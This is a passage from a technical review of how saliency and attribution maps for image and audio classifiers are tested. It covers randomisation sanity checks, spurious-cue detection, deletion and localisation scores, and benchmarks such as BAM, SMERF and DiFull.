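Replacing a background can give misleading results because the edited image is unlike any in the training data. If a dog is cut from a photo of a lawn and placed on a black background, the network's output may change because the lawn is gone or because the training data had no such jagged cutouts. The remove-and-retrain experiments showed that this effect can be large, since the networks regained most of the lost accuracy after training on the altered images.

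In *Lost in Context*, Adhikari, Kumar and colleagues (2024) measured the share of attribution that fell outside the object's outline, using four attribution methods from the Grad-CAM and full-gradient families, as well as Guided Backpropagation. When they replaced the backgrounds with black, noise or average values, about 30% of the attribution still fell on the background. In one comparison, maps for a ResNet-50 placed less than 40% of attribution on backgrounds of any kind and more than 30% on black ones, so background content accounted for less than ten percentage points.

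They see this as a sign that the methods credit suppressor variables, but their experiment does not rule out simpler explanations. A coarse Grad-CAM map spills over the edge of an object, and the dark side of an outline helps show the object's shape. The black also affected the network, lowering the ResNet-50's accuracy from 95.9% to 88.1%. Whatever the cause, testers can use an emptied background as a control. If the map marks it as strongly as the lawn, the highlight on the lawn is poor evidence that the network responds to grass.

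An unfamiliar object can also attract attribution. The watermark in *Feature salience* received the most attribution in networks trained without it. The maps barely showed which networks had learned it as a shortcut, but changing the test data showed this better. When the watermark became equally common on cats and dogs, the AUROC of the shortcut networks fell from 0.92 to 0.79, while networks trained with it on half of each class stayed at 0.89.

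*Feature salience* also describes a check on the attribution methods. The researchers retrained the networks on the same pictures but used high numbers for dark pixels instead of bright ones. The networks were about as accurate as before, yet two of the five methods now assigned less importance to the bright watermark than to the same area without it. These methods evidently respond to the size of the stored numbers, which is unrelated to what the picture shows.

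### Recordings with and without a second sound

A paired test set avoids artificial edits by using real examples with and without the suspected cue. In *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) chose five pairs of sounds that naturally occur together in AudioSet, a large collection of labelled recordings. For each pair, they trained one classifier on clips of the first sound that all contained the second, and another on clips of the first sound without the second. They then tested both classifiers on both kinds of clip.

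| Target and second sound | Trained with it: present | Trained with it: absent | Trained without it: present | Trained without it: absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liquid, female speech | 0.847 | 0.579 | 0.829 | 0.829 |
| Bird, wind | 0.889 | 0.713 | 0.845 | 0.762 |
| Car, male speech | 0.897 | 0.767 | 0.813 | 0.807 |
| Applause, laughter | 0.943 | 0.868 | 0.801 | 0.899 |
| Dog, clock | 0.791 | 0.797 | 0.821 | 0.856 |

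Each score is the average of the recall for the target sound and the recall for all other sounds, so a classifier that never answers "liquid" gets 0.5. Because the clips of other sounds were the same in both tests, the whole drop from 0.847 to 0.579 comes from the liquid clips, for which recall fell by about 54 percentage points.

Bolaños and colleagues count a shortcut as learned if the drop is statistically significant. It was significant for every pair except dog and clock, a control (p = 0.433).

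However, the target clips with and without the second sound are different recordings, and one set may be easier. The classifiers trained without the second sound help to check this. For liquid, such a classifier did equally well on both sets, so the missing speech almost certainly caused the drop. For birds, it did 0.083 better on the windy clips, which suggests that nearly half of the 0.176 drop may reflect easier recordings. For applause, it did worse on the clips with laughter, so the shortcut may be stronger than the 0.075 drop implies.

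The researchers then tested whether explanations could reveal the shortcuts. They used the random-forest maps from their earlier benchmark, silenced everything except the highest-ranked 10% of each recording, and had six audio-language models describe what was left. Another language model summarised the descriptions of 30 clips per class. A sound counted as a finding if at least three of the six models agreed on it.

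This clearly exposed three of the four learned shortcuts: laughter, male speech and, for liquid, "speaking". The wind appeared only as a "continuous sound", which a person would have to identify by listening. No clock appeared for the dog classifier.

Bolaños and colleagues report no false alarms, but a false alarm about the second sound was possible only for dog and clock, the one pair in which a classifier trained with a second sound did not come to rely on it. The applause classifier trained without laughter produced "crowd noise", "beep" and "explosion". The researchers explain the explosion as misheard applause and the beep as music cut short. Crowd noise may be a real but unplanned shortcut, since 21 of the 30 applause clips had crowd-related labels, and a paired test could settle that too.

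### Randomising the weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) introduced the test behind the third question in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and compared each new map with the original. In a second version, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them. If a map looks the same for this network as for one trained on the true labels, it can't be showing how the images relate to those labels.

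Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed in these tests, but the maps from Guided Backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM stayed the same no matter how many layers were randomized. Those unchanged maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no network.

The results for integrated gradients and gradient times input depended on how the researchers compared the maps. Suppose three pixels have values of 1, 0.1 and 0, and a linear model has weights of 2, −3 and 1. Gradient times input gives scores of 2, −0.3 and 0. With random weights of −1, 1 and 4, it gives −1, 0.1 and 0. Both nonzero scores have changed sign, but the pixels still rank in the same order by absolute score, so a heat map of absolute values would look much the same. In the experiments, the signed rankings became unrelated to the original almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, while a bird's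 shape remained visible in the maps after several more steps of randomization. A tester should therefore compare signed scores as well as pictures.

In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), Yona and Greenfeld object that the choice of task can decide the result of a sanity check. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a correct map for a trained network will mark that digit. If a random network's map marks it too, the two maps will look similar even if the method works correctly.

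One experiment used tasks in which only part of the image determined the label. In one task, the network saw two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso mattered. When the network had random weights, Guided Backpropagation marked both photographs. After the network had learned the task, with an accuracy of about 77%, Guided Backpropagation marked only the espresso. By this standard, it passes, as does the plain gradient.

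The reply shows that Guided Backpropagation can depend on training, but its evidence is example maps without similarity scores. It does not address the finding by Sixt and colleagues that the method's maps hardly depend on the later layers. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the randomisation test may be too weak to show which method is better. When a map suspiciously highlights a lawn, their work suggests testing with photographs that also contain another conspicuous object, because trained and random networks may both mark the dog if it is the only thing with sharp edges.

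### Searching for an unknown shortcut

All these tests require someone to suspect the background already. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked whether maps can raise that suspicion. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the images of one class, using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs.

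To confirm that a model relied on the cue, they added the cue to images the model had assigned to other classes and measured how often the model switched to the cue's class. They called a model "spurious" if it switched more than 85% of the time and "normal" if it switched less than 10% of the time for every cue and class. Anyone who already suspects a particular tag can run this check without a map.

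They then compared the maps of spurious and normal models in three ways:

| Maps compared | What a high similarity means |
|---|---|
| Spurious model on images with the cue, and a map marking only the cue | The method finds a known cue |
| Normal and spurious models on images with the cue | The method may raise a false alarm |
| Normal and spurious models on images without the cue | Nothing warns a user who has never seen the cue |

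The four attribution methods, all based on gradients, could detect the tag and the stripes when the cue was known, but did less well with the blur. They also tended to highlight the cue for models that did not use it. When the cue was unknown, they could not reliably reveal the problem. This last result is partly due to the design of the comparison, because an image without a tag has no tag to highlight. The design is still realistic, since an engineer may look only at ordinary images.

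*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a measure that can compare all types of explanation on this task. It is more hopeful, and argues that some types may be able to detect unknown cues.

Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. The participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Some saw SmoothGrad maps, others saw one of two other kinds of explanation, and a control group saw only the predictions. When participants had not been told about possible cues, none of the explanations helped them detect the problem. When they knew what to look for, the maps were still not effective. The only explanation that helped was a method that measures a model's sensitivity to concepts chosen by the user, and it helped only for visible cues.

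## Scoring maps against known answers

Judging maps by eye is unreliable, so researchers usually compare attribution methods with formulas. Some formulas measure how closely a map matches a region people marked in advance, and others measure how much the model's output changes when the highlighted parts are deleted. These formulas measure different things, and the choice of formula can reverse the ranking of methods.

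### What each score rewards

The pointing game checks only a map's highest point. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016), which introduced it, counts a hit if that point lies on an object of the named class or within 15 pixels of one. Photographers tend to centre their subjects, so always pointing at the middle scores 69.5% on the VOC 2007 photographs. Layer-wise relevance propagation scored 68.1% on one network. Pointing at the middle scores 42.6% on harder photographs, where the object is small and something of another class is also present.

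The best method in that work takes a map for a class such as "elephant" and subtracts the map for "not elephant". On the GoogleNet network, the subtraction raised the pointing score from 79.3% to 85.1%. But it also raised the error rate for drawing a box around the whole object from 38.7% to 57.0%. The subtraction probably leaves only the most distinctive part of the animal, which is enough for pointing but not for finding the animal's edges.

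When several pixels tie for the highest score, the Quantus library counts a hit if any of them lies on the object. This favours methods that give a whole super-pixel the same score. According to *Playing the network backward* (2026), two such methods, LIME and KernelSHAP (a version of Shapley values, applied here to super-pixels), lose most of their advantage when the software picks one of the tied pixels at random.

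Overlap scores compare the object's shape with the map's highest-ranked pixels, usually by intersection over union (IoU). Ranking AUC, or AUROC, measures how consistently pixels inside the object rank above those outside it. Neither depends on how much higher the inside pixels score.

As in the TRACE example, a target that covers 20% of an image and receives 30% of the attribution has a density of 1.5. This is more than its area alone would predict, but 70% of the attribution is still misplaced. The maximum density also depends on the target's size. It is 5 for this target, but only 1.25 for one that covers 80% of the image.

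Two maps with the same density can differ completely on the other scores. Suppose an image has 100 cells, 20 of which show the target. Map A gives each target cell 1.5% of the attribution and each background cell 0.875%. Map B gives 3% to each of ten target cells, 3.5% to each of twenty background cells, and nothing to the rest.

| Score | Map A | Map B |
|---|---|---|
| Density on the target | 1.5 | 1.5 |
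| Misplaced mass | 70% | 70% |
| Pointing game | Hit | Miss |
| IoU of the top 20 cells | 1 | 0 |
| Ranking AUC | 1 | 0.56 |

Map A gets a perfect result on three of the scores, although its attribution is spread thinly over the whole picture. The earth mover's distance, which XAI-TRIS uses, would also depend on how far map B's background cells are from the target.

### Object outlines as the answer

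Most tests on photographs use the object's outline as the ground-truth map. Somani and Prasad argue in their 2025 position paper, *Rethinking Explainer Trust*, that this confuses outlining an object with showing what the classifier used. An outline should cover the whole object, but a classifier may need only an aeroplane's wings or a bird's belly. It may also use real context, such as the perch or foliage that goes with a certain species. A map that correctly highlights only those parts, or the context, will score badly against the outline.

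On the VOC 2012 photographs, Somani and Prasad measured an IoU with the outlines of 0.70 for Grad-CAM, 0.55 for integrated gradients, 0.46 for LIME and 0.40 for KernelSHAP. The maps also disagreed with each other, with an IoU between Grad-CAM and LIME that was often below 0.4. Although the maps were poor outlines themselves, they contained enough information to find the object. When Somani and Prasad combined several maps and used the result to prompt SAM2, a general-purpose segmentation model, its outlines reached an IoU of 0.784, close to the 0.794 of a model trained on hand-drawn outlines.

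Chest X-rays raise the same difficulty. In one study, two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding, and researchers compared their outlines with maps from seven attribution methods and with outlines drawn independently by three other radiologists. Grad-CAM was generally the best method, but its overlap with the first pair's outlines was on average 24% lower than the second group's, and 76% lower for lung lesions. The methods did worst on findings that were small or had complicated shapes.

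The network detected tubes, pacemakers and other support devices very well, with an AUROC of 0.969, yet Grad-CAM's highest point lay on the device only 36% of the time. Grad-CAM's grid may be too coarse to locate a thin tube, or the network may recognise these patients by something other than the device. Comparing the maps with the outlines can't show which explanation is right. The outlines are also not fully reliable. For consolidation, a clouding of the lung, Grad-CAM overlapped with the reference outlines more than twice as much as the second group of radiologists did.

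### Deleting what the map marks

Deletion scores, a common form of faithfulness score, need no outlines. The tester removes the parts of the input in the order in which the map ranks them and averages the fall in the output over $L$ steps:

$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_{k=1}^{L}\bigl[f(x) - f(x^{(k)})\bigr]$$

Here $x^{(k)}$ is the input without its $k$ highest-ranked parts. Other versions measure the loss of accuracy over a whole data set.

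The accuracy version can give a map a higher score for marking a suppressor. Take the model $x_1 - x_2$ with $x_1 = s + d$ and $x_2 = d$, and add a third feature that the model doesn't use. Let $s$ be the label, 1 or −1, and let the distractor $d$ be Gaussian with a standard deviation of 3. The model is always right. Setting $x_1$ to zero leaves $-d$ and reduces accuracy to 50%. Setting $x_2$ to zero leaves $s + d$, which has the correct sign 63% of the time. Accuracy therefore drops by 37 percentage points when a map ranks the suppressor first, but doesn't change when a map ranks the unused feature first. A pattern map gives both features a score of zero, so it gets no credit for separating them.

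Wilming and colleagues derive that, for the best classifier on their two-feature data, removing the suppressor raises the expected squared error by $\alpha^2c^2s_1^2$. For a single input, removing it can raise or lower the logit. When $x_1 = 4$ and $x_2 = 3$, deleting $x_2$ raises the logit from 1 to 4, but when $x_1 = -2$ and $x_2 = -3$, it lowers the logit from 1 to −2.

A high deletion score is thus not evidence that the highlighted region is related to the label.

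Duplicated evidence distorts deletion scores, as it does occlusion. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2022), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, point out that if a model needs only one of two active inputs, a deletion test counts whichever it removes first as useless.

Some scoring methods keep the highlighted parts instead. Average Drop multiplies the image by the map and measures how much confidence the network loses, so a map that marks everything gets a perfect score. In *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) tested a map that gives every pixel 0.5 except for a single 0 and a single 1. This map only dims the photograph, but on 1,000 ImageNet images it did about as well as real attribution methods. It also scored well on ADCC, a composite score designed to penalise trivial maps, but not on ROAD. ROAD compares the effects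 of deleting the highest-ranked and the lowest-ranked pixels, filling the gaps by blending in their surroundings.

Domeniconi and colleagues tested the scores themselves by pasting circles, squares and triangles onto crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books, using the same backgrounds for every class. They then correlated each score with the maps' similarity to the true shapes. Average Drop had the weakest correlation, and their own score, ARCC, had the strongest. ARCC combines ROAD with measures of compactness and self-consistency. Some of its advantage may come from the data, because the pictures include very small shapes and ARCC rewards compact maps.

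Retraining the network after each deletion avoids testing it on unfamiliar images but adds a problem with negative scores. Hooker and colleagues found integrated gradients no better than a random ranking in their remove-and-retrain test. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, explain that part of an object can have a negative score because it is even stronger evidence for another class. Deleting the highest-scoring pixels first leaves that part in the image, and the retrained network learns from it. In their example, when pixels were ranked by absolute score and 90% were removed, accuracy was 6% lower than with random removal. The poor result for integrated gradients was therefore at least partly due to a flaw in the test.

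Cai and colleagues prefer to keep the top-ranked pixels and retrain on those, as one half of DiffROAR does. They also retrain only the network's final classification layers, which takes about a hundredth of the computation when done with a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training passes. Their method doesn't solve the problem of suppressors, because a suppressor left in the image also helps the retrained network.

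Deletion scores and known locations can thus favour different methods, as they did for the drum recordings of Bolaños and colleagues.

### Pasted objects and planted cues

A tester who builds the data can decide in advance what a network should use. In BAM (Benchmarking Attribution Methods), Yang pasted ten kinds of object onto ten kinds of scene, making 1,000 images of each combination. Every image has two labels, so one network can learn to classify the object and another the scene. When Yang removed the objects, the object network's accuracy fell from 91.1% to 9.7% (about chance), while the scene network's rose from 94.0% to 95.5%.

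BAM tests a map in three ways. First, the object should receive more attribution in the object network than in the scene network, and Grad-CAM showed the largest contrast of any map. Second, within the scene network, the object should receive less attribution than the part of the scene it covers. Grad-CAM and the plain gradient did best on this test. Finally, the map should hardly change when Yang adds a dog-shaped patch adjusted so that the network's outputs stay almost the same. Most methods other than Grad-CAM and the gradient gave the patch much more attribution than the original area in over 80% of images.

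The patch test is weaker evidence against those methods than it appears, because the adjustment brings the patch's total effect close to zero but not necessarily the effect of each part. If the dog's head raises a logit by 2 and its body lowers it by 2, a correct map should mark both. Yang's maps show only positive scores, so only the head would appear.

BAM shows only that an object matters more to one network than to another. Zhou and colleagues wanted a cue that a network cannot do without. Adding a watermark is not enough to guarantee this, because the network might still rely on the original picture. They therefore took photographs of two bird species and replaced the labels with random ones, so that the birds no longer predicted the label. Then they altered the images in one of the new classes by blurring an area, changing its brightness or hue, adding noise or inserting a watermark.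 A network that doesn't use the alteration is expected to be right only half the time.

Of 100 networks, 70 reached an accuracy above 95%. For these, nearly all the attribution should fall in the area where the alteration can appear, even in unaltered images, since its absence is also informative. None of the five attribution methods achieved this consistently. SHAP came closest, placing an average of 69% of the attribution in areas that averaged 40% of the image. That is a density of about 1.7 and a misplaced mass of 31%, compared with 60% for a uniform map. The methods often detected a watermark's presence better than its absence. Only SHAP with watermarks improved consistently when the alteration was more visible.

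I think the standard of 100% is slightly too strict. A network can detect that one area is unusually bright or blurred by comparing it with its surroundings. With random labels, those surroundings don't predict the label on their own, so they would be suppressors. Some of the misplaced 31% could therefore reflect real influence, though this explanation is less convincing for a watermark.

### Rules that combine several objects

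*Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar, 2022) tested whether maps can reveal more complicated reasoning. Its benchmark, SMERF, uses black 64 × 64 pixel images that may contain a letter A or B, a 10 × 10 pixel box and a 4 × 4 pixel box, all at random positions. The benchmark has twelve combinations of these objects and seven rules for labeling them.

Under a simple rule, the label is 1 if the large box is present. Under one of the complex rules, the label depends on the small box if the large box is present and on the letter if it is not. The researchers could test each combination separately to confirm that a network had learned the intended rule.

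A map counted as successful if more than half of its attribution fell on the relevant objects. With simple rules, most methods passed on average, but the gradient, SmoothGrad, DeConvNet and Guided Backpropagation did not. Only one version of DeepLIFT passed for every combination containing both relevant and irrelevant objects. With complex rules, most averages fell below one half. Integrated gradients, one of the better methods, highlighted essentially every object in the example images, so a viewer could not tell which rule the network used. Even with simple rules, adding irrelevant objects drew attribution away from the relevant one.

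The threshold is hard to meet for such small objects. The small box covers 16 of 4,096 pixels, so it would need a density of 128 to hold half of the attribution. A map can miss the threshold and still be far more concentrated than SHAP's maps in the bird experiment. Feature leakage may also explain the gradient's low scores, because the positions are random.

When Kim and colleagues replaced the black background with photographs of baseball stadiums, all the methods did worse. Even with simple rules, their worst cases fell far short of the threshold.

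### Cells that cannot affect the output

*Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2022) used grids of four photographs. In the existing version of this test, the grid pointing game, each photograph shows a different class, and a map's score is the share of its positive attribution that falls in the photograph of the class being explained. A uniform map scores 25%. *How to Probe* (2025) still uses this test. But if two photographs show different breeds of dog, the second dog may raise the logit for the first dog's breed, and a map that correctly highlights the second dog would get a lower score for it.

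Rao and colleagues therefore built a stricter version, DiFull, in which the network processes each cell separately and each class score depends on only one cell. They also put the same class in two opposite corners. Any attribution to the second copy must be an artefact, because that cell has no connection to the score.

At the input layer, the gradient, integrated gradients and related methods did poorly on the ordinary grid, placing positive attribution almost as often outside the correct cell as inside it, but they were nearly perfect on DiFull. Grad-CAM did well on the ordinary grid but worse on DiFull, where it marked both copies of the class. RISE did poorly on both, which is consistent with how it credits regions for being visible together.

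The perfect scores follow from the design, because a disconnected cell has a gradient of exactly zero. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that these scores do not show that the map is right within the connected cell.

Much of Grad-CAM's lead on the ordinary grid came from tracing the score back only to a late layer, which is easier than tracing it to the pixels. Integrated gradients did about as well when applied at the same layer. Blurring its pixel map also helped a great deal. On VGG11, a wide blur raised integrated gradients above Grad-CAM, even though it still traced the score through the whole network. Blurring lets neighbouring positive and negative scores cancel, so much of the apparent background attribution was fine-grained noise.

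### Why the rankings differ

The table compares the benchmarks. Its BAM column refers to the patch test, and its SMERF column refers to average results with simple rules.

| Method | BAM | Planted cue | SMERF | Ordinary grid | DiFull |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Among the best | Unreliable | Fails | Poor | Near perfect |
| Grad-CAM | Among the best | Unreliable | Passes | Good | Marks the second copy |
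| Integrated gradients | Poor | Not tested | Passes | Poor | Near perfect |
| Guided Backpropagation | Poor | Not tested | Fails | Poor | Near perfect |
| SHAP | Not tested | Best, but unreliable | Passes | Not tested | Not tested |

Most of these differences come from the scoring. BAM compares the attribution of one area in two situations, so noise present in both has little effect. The ordinary grid and SMERF add up all the attribution outside the target, so the same noise lowers the gradient's score. Grad-CAM's coarse maps suit BAM, where objects are a third to a half the size of the scene, and its averaging fault becomes obvious only when a disconnected cell contains the same class. The tests also use different networks and different versions of SHAP.

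FunnyBirds, a newer benchmark, takes its known answers from the network itself. It consists of computer-generated birds built from parts such as beaks, wings and tails. A part's true importance is the drop in the network's output when that part is removed. Training includes birds with missing parts so that these test images resemble the training data. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, extend this approach to black-and-white silhouettes, tables and time series. To make a time series, they follow the bird's outline and record its distance from the centre. They tested nine methods and found significant limitations.

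This design avoids unnatural images, but its ground truth is calculated in the same way as occlusion. It therefore gives no credit to duplicated evidence and penalises methods that split credit between the duplicates. In the tables, the intervention lowers a feature by one of 100 steps, which nearly measures its slope. Integrated gradients and SHAP measure contributions, which can rank features differently from slopes, as in the example of the two investments, so a low score can mean that a method measures something different from the ground truth.

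### How far the results carry over

Yang argues that a method that fails an easy test will probably fail harder ones, and Kim and colleagues treat scores on SMERF as a rough upper limit on performance in practice. The stadium backgrounds support this, but it doesn't always hold. A method with a coarse map can locate a large dog but fail on a box of 16 pixels. Conversely, edge filters scored well in XAI-TRIS without using the model.

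Failures with a known cause, such as Grad-CAM's averaging, generalize best beyond the benchmarks. Method rankings already change from one benchmark to the next, so they are a poor guide to how methods will perform elsewhere.

For this reason, Zhou and colleagues recommend a trial run before explaining a real model. The engineer trains a model that must rely on a known cue, then checks whether the chosen method finds that cue. If the engineer plants the cue in the project's own images, the backgrounds and object sizes will match those in the real task. The cue should also be about as faint as the artefacts the engineer worries about, because a method that finds a large watermark may still miss a slight change in brightness.
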